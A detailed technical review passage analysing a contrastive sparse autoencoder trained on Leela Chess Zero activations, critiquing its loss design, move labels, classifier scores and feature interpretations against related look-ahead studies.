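L0 is 73.3 on the training data and 73.4 on the validation data, and R² is 0.81 on both, so the autoencoder clearly hasn't memorised its training examples. But Poupart used the validation data to tune L0 and R², and positions from the same games may be in both sets. These similar results are therefore weak evidence about how the dictionary would do on other kinds of chess, such as games between beginners. On a poster for the same workshop, Poupart lists "SAE generalisation issues" among the limitations.

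Poupart also checked whether contrastive training had made the features more alike. The cosine similarities between feature directions were distributed similarly in the contrastive dictionary and a plain one, so the extra loss terms don't seem to have produced many near-identical features.

### Across layers and checkpoints

To compare layers, Poupart trained plain autoencoders, without pairs or a contrastive loss, at different depths of the four checkpoints. Later layers had more active features per input than earlier ones, and stronger checkpoints had fewer than weaker ones.

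Poupart suggests that later layers contain more refined and complex information, and that training compresses it, possibly into sharper features. This would make sense for chess, since an early layer can represent little more than the pieces and their immediate surroundings, while a late one may combine threats, plans and an evaluation. A stronger network might also use one precise feature where a weaker one uses several vague ones. However, Poupart warns that "conclusions must be drawn with care", and both trends may have a simpler explanation.

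L0 depends on the size of the activations. The L1 penalty shrinks a feature of length one and true strength s to s − λ/2, or to zero if that is negative. At λ = 0.4, a feature with a true strength of 0.15 stays off. If the next layer doubles every activation without adding information, the feature's true strength becomes 0.30 and it switches on at 0.10, which raises L0.

Poupart notes that the activations of different layers and models differ in amplitude, average and main directions of variation. In a residual tower, each block adds to what came before, so the activations could easily grow from layer to layer. If they also shrink as training goes on, stronger checkpoints will seem sparser because of the change in amplitude. The paper doesn't mention rescaling the activations to a common size, and it reports L0 for these dictionaries without the matching R². It would be better to adjust λ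 separately for each layer until every dictionary reached the same R², and then compare L0.

The sample is also small, with only four checkpoints. All four have the same design, and the stronger ones have presumably trained for longer, so the comparison can't separate playing strength from training time. Poupart proposes repeating the work on networks with different numbers of layers.

In a second comparison, Poupart looked for features that different networks share, measuring how much the most-activating examples of features in the last layer of checkpoint 4238 overlapped with those of features in each layer of checkpoint 4012. Poupart concludes that earlier layers have more universal features. But some pairs of features overlapped by 100%, and Poupart leaves open whether these are universal or merely overactive. A feature that responds to something trivial, such as the corner of the board,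 could appear in every layer and match perfectly, yet we would learn nothing about chess from it.

Matching features after training is awkward because each dictionary has its own list of features. Poupart suggests learning one list for all layers and checkpoints, with a separate encoder and decoder for each. The same feature would then have the same number everywhere, and we could see directly which layers it is active in.

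### Released files and software

Researchers who want to check these results can start from the released positions, activations, trained dictionaries and table of feature activations. The dictionaries are on Hugging Face in *lczero-planning/saes*, under a licence that allows free reuse, and the table is in *lczero-planning/features*. The dictionary files include a folder for checkpoint 4238, so a researcher could measure the missing R² for each half of the vector without training anything.

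Poupart also maintains lczerolens (2026), a free library for analysing Leela networks in PyTorch. It can convert a network from Leela's file format, run it on a position and return the network's top move. Ecosyste.ms' *lczerolens* lists several general interpretability tools that work with the library, including captum and nnsight. The autoencoder is separate code in the demo.

The *lczerolens* library can also draw values on a chessboard as a heat map. When Black is to move, the example on its PyPI page reverses the ranks of the heat map, which undoes the flip in Leela's input.

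The library has changed since 2024. The demo's code loads networks through ModelWrapper, while newer examples use LczeroModel, so rerunning the original scripts will probably require an older version of the library.

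## How the contrastive sparse autoencoder pairs good and bad continuations

A plain sparse autoencoder learns from one position at a time. A feature that is active on e5 may mark a knight already there or one that the network's top-ranked move would put there. The activations probably contain both kinds of information, because the policy head computes the next move from them. The dictionary doesn't separate features about the current board from features about what comes next, so someone would have to sort all 2,048 by hand. Poupart's contrastive version is meant to do this sorting during training. It compares a good and a bad continuation from the same root position and divides the features into c-features, for what the two continuations share, and d-features, for what differs between them.

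Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, introduced this kind of comparison for AlphaZero to find dynamic concepts, which appear only over a sequence of positions. For each root, they took the continuation that AlphaZero's tree search preferred and others that it rated lower or visited less. They then looked for a sparse vector v with v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every depth, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations on the preferred and the inferior continuation. Such a vector represents something the preferred continuation has more of, such as piece activity. For plans that avoid something, such as the loss of a piece, they reversed the inequality. Because the search may choose arbitrarily between two equally good lines, they filtered out pairs with similar evaluations and visit counts. They solved a separate optimisation problem for each vector, whereas Poupart trains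 one dictionary on all the pairs.

### From one root to two lists of features

A plus sign marks the optimal continuation and a minus sign the suboptimal one, as in Poupart's equations. The caption of the paper's overview figure reverses the signs. Starting from the root s₀, a program plays out both continuations and picks a later position from each, s⁺ and s⁻. In the examples on Hugging Face, s⁺ and s⁻ are always the same number of half-moves after the root, between 10 and 15. One root can therefore appear up to six times. This may be why the main set in lczero-planning's *activations* has 620,000 rows, although Poupart sampled only 220,000 roots.

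The network runs on all three positions. For each square, the method joins the root's vector to each of the other two:

h⁺ = [h(s₀); h(s⁺)]

h⁻ = [h(s₀); h(s⁻)]

The same encoder processes both joined vectors, one after the other. The first part of its output is c and the rest is d, so each square has four lists of strengths: c⁺ and d⁺ from the optimal continuation, and c⁻ and d⁻ from the suboptimal one. The decoder then reconstructs each joined vector from its own c and d.

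At the start of training, c-features and d-features differ only in their position in the list, so the loss has to give them different roles. One solution is for the encoder to compute c from only the root's half of the input, which makes c⁺ and c⁻ identical. The c-features then reconstruct the root and give a first estimate of the later position, as if nothing had changed. The d-features correct this estimate. If a white knight reaches e5 only in the optimal continuation, c describes the empty square, and a d-feature for the knight is active in d⁺ and zero in d⁻.

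### The loss terms

The basic loss applies to both joined vectors. Its reconstruction error keeps the autoencoder from switching off every feature, and its sparsity penalty keeps it from copying the activations number by number.

Poupart then adds the contrastive loss:

contrastive loss = ‖c⁺ − c⁻‖₁ + ‖d⁺ ⊙ d⁻‖₁

The first term sums the differences between the two strengths of each c-feature. Without it, c-features could respond to the later positions, and differences between the continuations could appear in either list. The second term multiplies the two strengths of each d-feature and sums the products. Without it, d-features could describe the root or anything else that both continuations share.

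For example, take two c-features and three d-features:

| Feature | Strength in the optimal continuation | Strength in the suboptimal continuation | Contribution to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First c-feature | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Second c-feature | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First d-feature | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second d-feature | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Third d-feature | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The contrastive loss is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. The first two d-features add nothing to the loss, however strong they are, because each is active in only one continuation. The third is active in both, and reducing its weaker strength by a small amount lowers the product by 0.5 times that amount, while reducing its stronger strength by the same amount lowers the product by only 0.4 times that amount. Training therefore tends to switch the feature off where it is already weaker.

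The product penalizes weak features only lightly. A shared feature with strengths of 2 and 1.6 adds a penalty of 3.2 in d but only 0.4 in c, so it belongs in c. At strengths of 0.1 and 0.08, the penalty is 0.008 in d and 0.02 in c, which favors d. With the same 20% gap, the penalties are equal when the larger strength is 0.25. Poupart's total feature strength of about 27 across 73 active features averages 0.37, so many features could be near or below that point. Both terms also use unscaled strengths, so dividing the strengths by ten and making the directions ten times longer would cut the 0.7 in the example to 0.052.

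After training, the contrastive loss was still 10.7 on both the training and validation data, so the separation is incomplete. Poupart reports only the sum of the loss's two terms, so we can't tell whether the c-features still differ or the d-features still overlap.

The contrastive loss would allow every c-feature to stay at zero, since c⁺ and c⁻ would then be equal and their difference would add nothing to the loss. The d-features would then have to describe the root as well. A d-feature for a castled king in the root would be active in both continuations and incur the product penalty, but the dictionary could avoid this with two copies of the feature, one active only with optimal later positions and the other only with suboptimal ones. To make the c-features describe the root, Poupart adds a second reconstruction error and sparsity penalty, computed by reconstructing the root's vector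 from c⁺ alone and from c⁻ alone. Describing the root again in d would then only increase the sparsity penalty.

The last term comes from a linear classifier that uses the d-features to predict which continuation they came from:

classifier loss = −log P(d⁺) − log(1 − P(d⁻))

P is the probability that the classifier assigns to "optimal". If the classifier always outputs 0.5, the loss is 1.39. If it outputs 0.8 for the optimal continuation and 0.3 for the suboptimal one, the loss is 0.58.

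The classifier term is the only one that depends on which continuation is the good one; the others keep the same value if we exchange plus and minus. A feature for a rook on an open file could be active on the optimal side of one pair and the suboptimal side of the next without raising the contrastive loss. Without the classifier, the d-features distinguish the two continuations but needn't have any consistent connection with good play. Adding it lets them capture both of Schut and colleagues' kinds of plan, since a feature that is active mainly in suboptimal continuations may represent something the good ones avoid.

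It isn't clear whether the classifier influenced the dictionary. The paper introduces it together with the losses but presents its results as a check, and Poupart's workshop poster describes the training loss as the basic loss plus the contrastive loss. If Poupart fitted the classifier only afterwards, the labels "optimal" and "suboptimal" weren't used to train the dictionary. Either way, the classifier did only slightly better than chance. The paper also doesn't give the relative weights of the loss terms, which would affect how strictly c and d separate.

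### Content that fits neither list

We can test the design by following one piece of content, such as a white knight on e5, through the possible cases.

| Root | Optimal continuation | Suboptimal continuation | Where the losses put the knight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | Present | c |
| Absent | Present | Absent | d⁺ |
| Present | Present | Absent | c, with a correction in d⁻ |
| Absent | Present | Present | No natural place |

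In the first case, neither continuation changes the vector at e5, so the two joined vectors are identical. Because they go through the same encoder, d⁺ and d⁻ are identical too. The product term becomes the sum of the squared strengths, which is zero only if every d-feature is off. With the d-features off, the c-features have to reconstruct both halves of the vector by themselves. If the vectors are almost identical, the pressure to turn the d-features off is almost as strong.

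That is reasonable for a method designed to find differences, but a plan can depend on a piece that never moves. If a bishop on g5 maintains a pin in both continuations and only one of them exploits it, the bishop's square may contribute little to d. The effect is probably weaker in the last layer, because earlier layers could have mixed in information from the rest of the board.

The last row is a bigger problem, and the first example on Hugging Face shows how it can arise. In the root, White is to move and Black has a knight on d4. Ten half-moves later, Black has lost the knight in both continuations. If the network represents this fact somewhere on the board, a d-feature for it would be active in both continuations, so the product term would penalise it. The product term would not penalise a c-feature, but c is supposed to describe the root, where Black still has the knight. The dictionary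 could still use a c-feature whose direction is zero in the root's half, though the sparsity penalty would apply to it again in the root's own loss.

The autoencoder could also learn two d-features for the lost knight, one for each continuation. For each feature, the product of its activations in the two continuations would be zero because it is active in only one. Someone reading the dictionary might then conclude that one feature represents a good plan and the other a bad one, although both represent the same lost knight.

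Poupart's two lists have to cover three kinds of content: what was there at the root, what changed in both continuations, and what changed in only one. Adding a third list for changes common to both, or comparing three continuations, might fix this.

### How the program chooses moves

Poupart considered choosing the optimal moves by a weighted sum of the network's three outputs:

U = α · V + β · M + γ · P

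V is the value of the position after the move, M is a bonus based on the estimated number of moves left that favours quick wins and slow losses, and P is the policy's output for the move. The program runs the network on the current position and on every position one move away, but doesn't search further. In Schut and colleagues' work, AlphaZero's preferred continuations came from a full tree search.

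To choose the weights, Poupart had each version play matches against the raw policy, meaning the same network using only its policy output. After a random search over the weights, the paper reports eight combinations. These four don't use the moves-left bonus:

| Weight on value (α) | Weight on policy (γ) | 1893 | 3051 | 4012 | 4238 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.18 | −0.48 | −0.73 | −0.78 | −0.55 |
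| 1 | 0.25 | −0.17 | −0.45 | −0.65 | −0.63 | −0.48 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.10 | −0.35 | −0.67 | −0.48 | −0.40 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.03 | −0.13 | −0.15 | −0.05 |

The column headings are the checkpoints' ratings. Poupart calls the scores win rates, but some are negative, so they are presumably wins minus losses, divided by the number of games. The four combinations with β = 0.5 averaged between −0.54 and −0.36. Of the 32 results, 30 are negative.

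The paper doesn't give the number of games. Every score matches a multiple of 1/60 after rounding, which suggests 60 games per match. The two positive scores would then come from a margin of two games each. Even the average of −0.05 would be within the range of chance, so the best combination played about as well as the raw policy.

It also resembled the raw policy most closely, because results improved steadily as γ increased. One possible reason is that the 2026 version of the lczerolens code adds the policy's output as it stands, and elsewhere treats that output as an unnormalised score, which can differ between moves by several points. The value only ranges from −1 to 1, so at γ = 1 the sum would often pick the same move as the policy alone. The moves-left bonus hardly matters in this version, since the code caps it at 0.0345 and sets it to zero unless the value is above 0.8 or below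 −0.8.

The value term may also have the wrong sign. Leela evaluates a position from the perspective of the player to move. After a move, that player is the opponent, so a program must reverse the sign to choose good moves. The sampler in the 2026 version of lczerolens adds the value without a visible reversal. If the 2024 matches used the same calculation, the value term favoured moves that helped the opponent, and the poor results would be weak evidence about whether a correct combination could beat the policy.

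Poupart probably generated the final continuations with the raw policy. He writes only that the dataset used the best strategy from the matches, but "policy" appears in the names of the main set of activations and of the main checkpoint's folder in lczero-planning's *saes*.

### What the labels mean

In that case, the optimal move is the one Leela ranks first without search. To get a suboptimal move, Poupart removes the optimal one and draws from the rest in proportion to their probabilities. The drawn move may be a blunder, or it may be just as good as the optimal one. Suppose the policy gives three moves probabilities of 45%, 44% and 11%. With the first removed, the second has an 80% chance of becoming the "suboptimal" move, although its original probability was almost equal to the first's. If there is only one good move, like the Kg7 that Leela rated at 92.8%, the draw will almost certainly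 produce a bad one.

Schut and colleagues' filter would remove many of the pairs whose continuations are almost equally good. Poupart doesn't mention a similar filter, so some pairs probably have nearly arbitrary labels. No dictionary could learn a reliable difference between good and bad play from those pairs.

The first example on Hugging Face shows that the labels can conflict with the network's own evaluation. At the root, the network gives White an 11% chance of winning and a 51% chance of losing. White's winning chance is 93% after ten half-moves of the optimal continuation and 96% after ten half-moves of the suboptimal one. If both sides played well in the optimal continuation, a probable loss shouldn't become a near-certain win, so either the policy made a serious mistake for Black or the evaluation of the root was wrong.

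One possible explanation is that both players avoid their best moves in the suboptimal continuation, though the paper doesn't specify this. In the example, Black's queen goes from c7 to b7 and straight back, which looks aimless. If both sides play badly, their mistakes can cancel out, and the final position may be no worse for the player who was to move at the root. For a clean comparison, only that player should deviate from the best moves.

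The classifier could also use a shortcut. At a depth of ten or more, the seven previous boards in Leela's input all come from the continuation. If the program supplied this history, the activations for a later position may contain traces of recent odd moves, such as a queen going back and forth. A d-feature could use these traces to identify the suboptimal continuation without representing anything about a plan. A simple check would be to encode both later positions again with their histories replaced by copies of the current board. Even then, the positions themselves may look unlike normal play after ten or more moves that the policy ranked below its first choice.

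Poupart acknowledges that the sampling choices may have introduced biases, and leaves open how deep the later positions should be and how many moves the two continuations may share. In the released examples, the continuations differ from the first move and are compared at least ten half-moves later, when many of the differences between them are unrelated to that move. Comparing positions after one or two half-moves would tie the differences more closely to the first move, though a longer plan might not be visible yet.

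Better labels would require more computation. The 2026 version of lczerolens can choose moves by tree search, with 100 simulations per move by default. For 200,000 roots with two continuations of 15 half-moves each, that would take up to 600 million network runs, compared with 6 million for the raw policy. Keeping the existing continuations and training only on pairs where a search rates the optimal first move clearly higher than the other would require less computation.

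## Whether the contrastive dictionary captures plans

If contrastive training works as intended, the c-features describe the root and any trace of a plan is in the d-features. Poupart checked this on test positions that had played no part in choosing the settings:

| | c-features | d-features | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead (active on under 0.1% of inputs) | 153 | 0 | 153 |
| Dense (active on over 10%) | 58 | 119 | 177 |
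| Entropy over squares | 2.18 | 2.33 | 2.25 |
| Entropy over continuations | 2.81 | 3.24 | 3.02 |
| Classifier precision | 0.541 | 0.575 | 0.584 |
| Classifier recall | 0.534 | 0.557 | 0.571 |
| Classifier F1 | 0.537 | 0.566 | 0.578 |

The entropies for all features lie about halfway between those for the two lists, which suggests that each list has 1,024 features. If so, about 15% of the c-features are dead and about 12% of the d-features are dense.

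Dead features are mostly wasted space, and here they suggest that fewer features would have been enough for the root. The dense d-features matter more to whether the dictionary captures plans, because a specific plan, such as bringing a rook to the h-file, shouldn't show up on a tenth of all inputs. The 177 dense features make up at least 18 of the 73 features active on an average input, or about a quarter.

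### How widely the features spread

The more evenly a feature's activity is spread, the higher its entropy. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of its activity on each square, the entropy is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

A feature active on only one square has an entropy of 0. Activity split evenly between two squares gives 0.69, and an even split between four gives 1.39. If one square has 70% of the activity and three others have 10% each, the entropy is 0.94, the same as an even spread over about 2.6 squares.

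By this conversion, the c-features spread over the equivalent of 9 squares and 17 continuations, and the d-features over 10 squares and 26 continuations. Poupart concludes that the c-features have overfitted certain continuations and act as look-up tables. But these are test continuations that were not in the training data, so the dictionary could only have memorised similar ones, perhaps from the same games.

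The continuation figures are also too low to come from the full test set. With two continuations for each of its 20,000 roots, the set would give 40,000 inputs. A feature active on at least 0.1% of them would appear in at least 40, for an entropy of 3.69 or more. The d-features average 3.24, although none is dead. Poupart probably used a smaller sample, and in a sample of a few hundred continuations, a spread over 17 would be much less suspicious.

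Poupart also clustered the test samples twice, once by their c-features and once by their d-features. The resulting clusters hardly matched, which he takes as a sign that the two kinds of features represent different things. The comparison lacks a control, and two random halves of the c-features might also produce clusters that don't match.

He then measured how mixed each cluster was:

| Average entropy within a cluster, as printed | c-features | d-features |
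|---|---|---|
| Over squares | 2.2 | 2.53 |
| Over optimal and suboptimal | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| Over continuations | 0.57 | 0.62 |

The middle row can't be right, because a label with two values has an entropy of at most 0.69. The last two rows are almost certainly swapped. With that corrected, the entropy over optimal and suboptimal is 0.57 for c and 0.62 for d, which correspond to splits of roughly 26 to 74 and 31 to 69. If the method worked perfectly, the c-clusters would be split evenly and the d-clusters would be more one-sided. Instead, the c-clusters are slightly more one-sided, but the clusters vary so much that Poupart reasonably finds no clear difference.

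### Telling good lines from bad ones

The classifier for optimal and suboptimal continuations is a more direct test. Precision is the share of its "optimal" predictions that are correct, recall is the share of optimal examples it identifies, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

Each root supplies one continuation of each kind, so guessing at random would score about 0.5 on all three measures. F1 is a poor guide here because a classifier that labels every continuation "optimal" has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.667, which is higher than anything in the table.

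Accuracy is easier to interpret. Given 1,000 optimal and 1,000 suboptimal examples, the d-feature classifier would label 557 of the optimal ones and about 412 of the suboptimal ones "optimal", for an accuracy of 57%. The same calculation gives 54% for the c-features and 58% for both lists together, compared with 50% for guessing.

If the c-features were identical in the two continuations, the classifier would give the same answer for both and get exactly one right, for an accuracy of 50%. Its accuracy is 54%, so some information about the continuations has leaked into c.

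Poupart writes that the classifier does better with c-features than with d-features, but the paper's table has d ahead on all three measures. Poupart has posted only one version of the preprint, from June 2024, the workshop record contains only the abstract, and the poster leaves out the classifier, so none of these resolves the contradiction. The table is more likely to be right, since its other rows agree with the text and the signal should be in the d-features. However, the sentence about the classifier begins with "Notably", which would suit a surprising result. If that sentence is correct, the separation failed at its main purpose. Rerunning the classifier on the released dictionary could show which is right.

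According to Poupart's project page, workshop reviewers called the scores "barely above threshold levels" and complained that there was no proper statistical analysis. But a low score is weaker evidence against the dictionary than it seems, because the dictionary sees only one square at a time. If the classifier could tell the answer from one square in six and guessed on the rest, it would be right 58% of the time. A majority vote over 64 independent squares, each with an accuracy of 58%, would be right about 90% of the time. Squares on the same board are far from independent, so the real gain would be smaller. Poupart doesn't report any test that combines them.

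Even a high score wouldn't prove that the features represent plans, since odd moves in the suboptimal continuations could also give them away.

### Removing features on chess puzzles

The reviewers also wanted a comparison with plain autoencoders and evidence that the features affect the network's moves. Poupart's workshop poster addresses both with an ablation study on puzzles from the chess site Lichess. He first recorded the network's perplexity on the puzzles, then replaced its activations with the dictionary's reconstruction and recorded R². He then removed each feature in turn and measured perplexity and R² again.

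Perplexity measures how little probability a model gives to the right answers. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* defines it for language models as the exponential of the average negative log probability. The poster doesn't define it for chess, but the right answers are presumably the puzzle's solution moves. If the network gives two such moves probabilities of 50% and 12.5%, the perplexity is 4, the same as if the network were choosing among four equally likely moves each time. If removing a feature cuts the second probability to about 3%, the perplexity rises to about 8.

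According to the poster, removing contrastive features affected perplexity more, while removing plain features affected R² more. This is the only published evidence that the contrastive version finds features that matter more for play. But Poupart presents it only as a density plot, without the number of puzzles, the average effects or a significance test. The poster lists "shallow feature relevance analysis" among its limitations.

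The choice of baseline could explain the perplexity result. The poster mentions the original network's perplexity but not its perplexity after reconstruction alone. Suppose the original perplexity is 2, the contrastive reconstruction raises it to 3, and the plain one raises it to 2.5. Removing a useless feature would then appear to raise perplexity by 1 in the contrastive dictionary and by 0.5 in the plain one. The comparison is fair only if the study first subtracted the increase caused by each reconstruction.

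The R² result may have a similarly mundane cause. If one dictionary uses fewer active features to reconstruct the same activations, each feature contributes more, and removing one lowers R² more. The poster doesn't report L0 for either dictionary.

It is also unclear what the contrastive dictionary received as input. It needs a root and a later position, but a puzzle begins with a single position. The later position could have come from the puzzle's solution or from the network's own moves. If the study changed only the root's activations, it mostly tested c-features, because those are trained to reconstruct the root.

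The poster calls the effect on perplexity "planning impact", but the experiment doesn't show that the features involve planning. Removing a feature for an undefended queen would also make the network worse at puzzles, even though such a feature needn't involve any later move.

### Look-ahead in Leela's transformers

Other studies, which did not use dictionaries, have found better evidence that a Leela network represents future moves. The first was *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024), which examined a 15-layer transformer with 109 million parameters, run without search.

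The test puzzles are the roughly 22,500, out of 900,000 from Lichess, that Leela solved but a weaker network didn't. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to capture it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4, which is the third move counting both players' moves. If the network looks ahead, it should already represent something about the rook's move when it chooses the knight's.

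To test this, Jenner and colleagues used activation patching. They made a small change to each puzzle, such as removing a piece, that altered Leela's preferred move but had little effect on the weaker network. They then ran Leela on the original puzzle and swapped in the activations from the changed version at one square and one layer. At the tenth layer, patching the third move's destination (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability from 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the unrelated squares averaged 0.55.

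They also found that one attention head, a component that moves information between squares, often carries information from the third move's destination to the first move's. Setting that single connection to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. A probe could predict the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

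These experiments cover only hard tactical puzzles that Leela solves, and they follow one line of play at a time. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended them to the fifth and seventh moves. The probes were less accurate for later moves, but even for the seventh they did better than probes on a random network. The mechanism also depended on the type of position. The attention head identified by Jenner and colleagues mattered most when the opponent captured on the first move's destination square, as in the knight sacrifice.

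Cruz also collected 609 puzzles in which Leela rated two good first moves almost equally. Disrupting the destination square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line. We would expect this if the network were comparing the two lines, but Cruz cautions that the results can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

A network can also represent the right plan and then play something else. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examined the moves the same transformer would choose if its later layers contributed nothing. They found 8,648 puzzles in which the correct move ranked first at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. About 87% involved a sacrifice, and in most cases the final choice was a quiet move.

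Look-ahead was still present in these "forgotten" puzzles. Probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, against 90% on solved puzzles. In some of the puzzles, patching confirmed look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first just before the last layer. Cutting the one attention connection made the correct move lose first place in 30% of these. Sandmann and colleagues shifted the activations to make the network give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats, and it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change gained 519 solutions and lost 129.

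### What a plan feature would have to do

These studies suggest a two-part test for a plan feature. The feature should carry information about a specific later move before that move is played, and altering the feature should change the move the network chooses now. In the knight sacrifice, such a feature might be active on h4 in the starting position, and removing it should make the knight move less likely. We should measure the knight move's probability as well as whether it is the network's top choice, because the forgotten puzzles show that a plan can be active even when the network prefers another move.

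Poupart's d-features have trouble with the first part, because the dictionary receives the later position as well as the root. If a d-feature marks a rook on h4, the rook may already be there in the later position. By contrast, Jenner and colleagues' network received only the starting board. Anything the network plans at the root is in the root's activations, which are the same for both continuations, so the contrastive loss tends to push it into the c-features. That leaves the d-features to describe how the two later positions differ, and much of that difference can be unplanned.

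The method could still find plans indirectly. For example, a d-feature could be active only when the root's activations point to a rook move and the rook has arrived in the later position. A plain autoencoder can't learn this connection because it is trained on one position at a time. To look for such features, we could keep the later position and replace the root with one from another game. This would change the activation of a feature that connects the two positions, but not of one that only describes the later board.

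A contrastive dictionary needs no list of plans, whereas Jenner and colleagues needed puzzles with known solutions and a guess about which squares to examine. The dictionary could also, in principle, find slow manoeuvres in quiet positions, which tactical puzzles leave out. Starting both continuations from the same root is a useful control, because anything true of the root, such as White being a rook ahead, applies equally to both lines and can't by itself explain a difference between them.

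Poupart's results don't yet include any feature that passes both parts of the test. The labels may be part of the problem. If his network also misses sacrifices, the "optimal" continuation would begin with a quiet, inferior move, and the winning sacrifice could end up in the "suboptimal" one.

He may also have trained the dictionary on too late a layer. In the transformer, the third move's destination mattered most in the middle and later layers, but after the twelfth layer the first move's destination mattered more. Cruz's probes for future moves also became much less accurate at the last layer. The main set of activations from lczero-planning, like the demo, apparently uses the last layer. If convolutional networks follow the same pattern, much of the information about later moves would be gone by that layer, and a dictionary trained on activations from a few blocks earlier would have a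 better chance of finding it.

Another possibility is that Poupart's network does little look-ahead. Its ten blocks have only about 3 million convolutional weights, while all three look-ahead studies ran their main experiments on the same, much larger transformer. Repeating the patching experiment on Poupart's network would show whether it represents later moves and, if so, in which layers.

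## Features reported in Leela's residual networks

Poupart discusses four of the dictionary's 2,048 features individually. He links one to protection and another to rook threats. He lists the other two as unwanted. One is active mostly on a1, and the other is active on almost the whole board in a single continuation. He interpreted all four by looking at boards, so the interpretations depend on which boards he looked at.

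### From strengths to a meaning

A new feature has a direction and a strength on every square vector, but no label. To interpret it, a researcher runs the network and the encoder on many positions and sorts the square vectors by the feature's strength. For each vector near the top of the list, the researcher draws a heat map of the feature's strength on all 64 squares of the board it came from, then looks for something the boards have in common, such as "a rook can give check from this square".

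That description is still a guess, and the strongest examples can't test it because they suggested it. Counterexamples are more likely among the weaker activations. Suppose a researcher sorts a feature's activations into three bands and draws 20 boards at random from each:

| Strength | Share of the feature's activations | Boards that fit the description |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 4 | 1% | 19 of 20 |
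| 2 to 3 | 9% | 12 of 20 |
| Below 2 | 90% | 3 of 20 |

The description fits 95% of the strongest activations but only about 20% of all activations. The researcher should also look at boards where a rook can give check and the feature is off, because the feature may cover only checks along a file.

A program can do both checks if a concept is defined by a written rule. The post *evaluating sparse autoencoders with board game models* defines about 1,000 such concepts, and *Playing Dumb* (2026) uses 93 labelled concepts to assess dictionaries for Maia-2, a network that predicts human moves. Poupart's interpretations are based only on visual inspection.

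### Matrix factorisation on AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues had already read directions from heat maps in 2021, using non-negative matrix factorisation on AlphaZero. The method puts all the square vectors from one block into a matrix Z, one per row, and looks for two smaller matrices whose product comes close to it:

minimise ‖Z − ΩF‖², with no negative entries in Ω or F

The rows of F are the 36 directions, or factors, and each row of Ω contains the strengths of the factors on one square. For example, suppose three squares have the activations (2, 0, 1), (0, 3, 0) and (2, 3, 1). Two factors, (2, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 0), reproduce all three exactly. The first square has strengths 1 and 0, the second 0 and 1, and the third 1 and 1. The heat maps are easier to interpret because the method can't subtract factors, so an active factor always adds to the square's activations.

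Unlike a sparse autoencoder, this method has no penalty on active factors and no trained encoder. To get the strengths for a new position, we keep F fixed and solve for the new rows of Ω. With only 36 factors, each one also has to account for a lot of the activations. A rare pattern, such as a smothered mate, probably won't get its own factor because it contributes so little to the total error.

This may be why the factors that the researchers could explain concern where pieces can move, which is a feature of every position. They found one for short diagonal moves, one for the number of opposing pieces that can reach a square, and one for the player's own promising moves. The factor for opposing pieces would be the easiest to verify, because a program can count those pieces and compare the count with the factor's strength.

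McGrath and colleagues displayed the factors on 50 randomly selected positions, so weak activations and blank areas appear as often as they normally do, which isn't the case when a researcher looks only at the strongest examples. Fifty boards have 3,200 squares, and an average feature in Poupart's dictionary would be active on about 115 of them, enough for a first impression. But a feature active on only 0.1% of squares would appear about three times, so for rare features a researcher also needs the strongest examples. Even with random boards, most of the factors in AlphaZero's later blocks remained unexplained.

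### The protection feature

Poupart shows two boards for the feature he links to protection. On the first, the feature is active on the king, on a traditional safe place for the king, and on the path between them. On the second, Black's king is in serious danger, and Poupart suggests that bringing the queen back might be a safe move.

On one board the king walks to safety, and on the other a different piece comes to help it. "Protection" could describe both, but it would also describe a large share of all chess positions. The first board alone fits several narrower descriptions, since the feature could mark squares the king can reach in a few moves, squares sheltered by pawns, or the route of a move Leela is considering.

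Endgame positions would help distinguish these interpretations, because with few pieces left the king usually belongs in the centre and a corner behind pawns is no longer a good destination. If the feature stays active along the path to the corner, it probably marks reachable or sheltered squares, whether or not the king needs protection.

Poupart also doesn't say whether the heat map is drawn on the root or on a later position. It could be either, because each strength in the contrastive dictionary describes one square in both. He acknowledges that he paid little attention to comparing the two boards, although he thinks such comparisons might suit the method better. If the first board is the root and the king has reached the safe square in the later position, the feature may only record where the king went.

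### The rook-threat feature

On one of the two boards for this feature, a black rook should move to the most active square to give check. On the other, a white rook should capture a knight. These boards have more in common than the examples for the protection feature, because a rook has a forcing move on both. Poupart kept only this feature for his workshop poster.

Two boards still leave several possibilities open. A researcher could decide between them by editing the first board and running the network again:

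| What the feature might mark | Change to the board | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| A threat by a rook | Replace the rook with a queen that can give the same check | Off |
| Any square a rook can reach | Move the king so that the rook move no longer gives check or makes another threat | Still on |
| The move Leela prefers | Add a stronger move elsewhere and leave the check available | Off |

The last row matters because the moves in Poupart's captions are his judgement of what a player should do, and he doesn't report whether Leela's policy head ranks them first. If the feature follows the policy head's top-ranked move, the two rooks could be a coincidence, and other strong examples should involve other pieces.

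Poupart points out that the feature activates for both black and white. Leela's input makes this almost automatic, so it is weak evidence of an abstract concept. In an example from lczerolens' *Encode Boards*, Black is to move and has rooks on a8 and d8. The plane for "our rooks" contains Black's rooks, and the reversed ranks put them on a1 and d1. White rooks on a1 and d1 with White to move would look the same in that plane. A feature for the mover's rooks therefore covers both colours without the network having to learn that they are related. It would be more surprising if the feature responded to threats by the mover's rooks and the opponent's rooks in the same position.

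### What hand-picked examples can show

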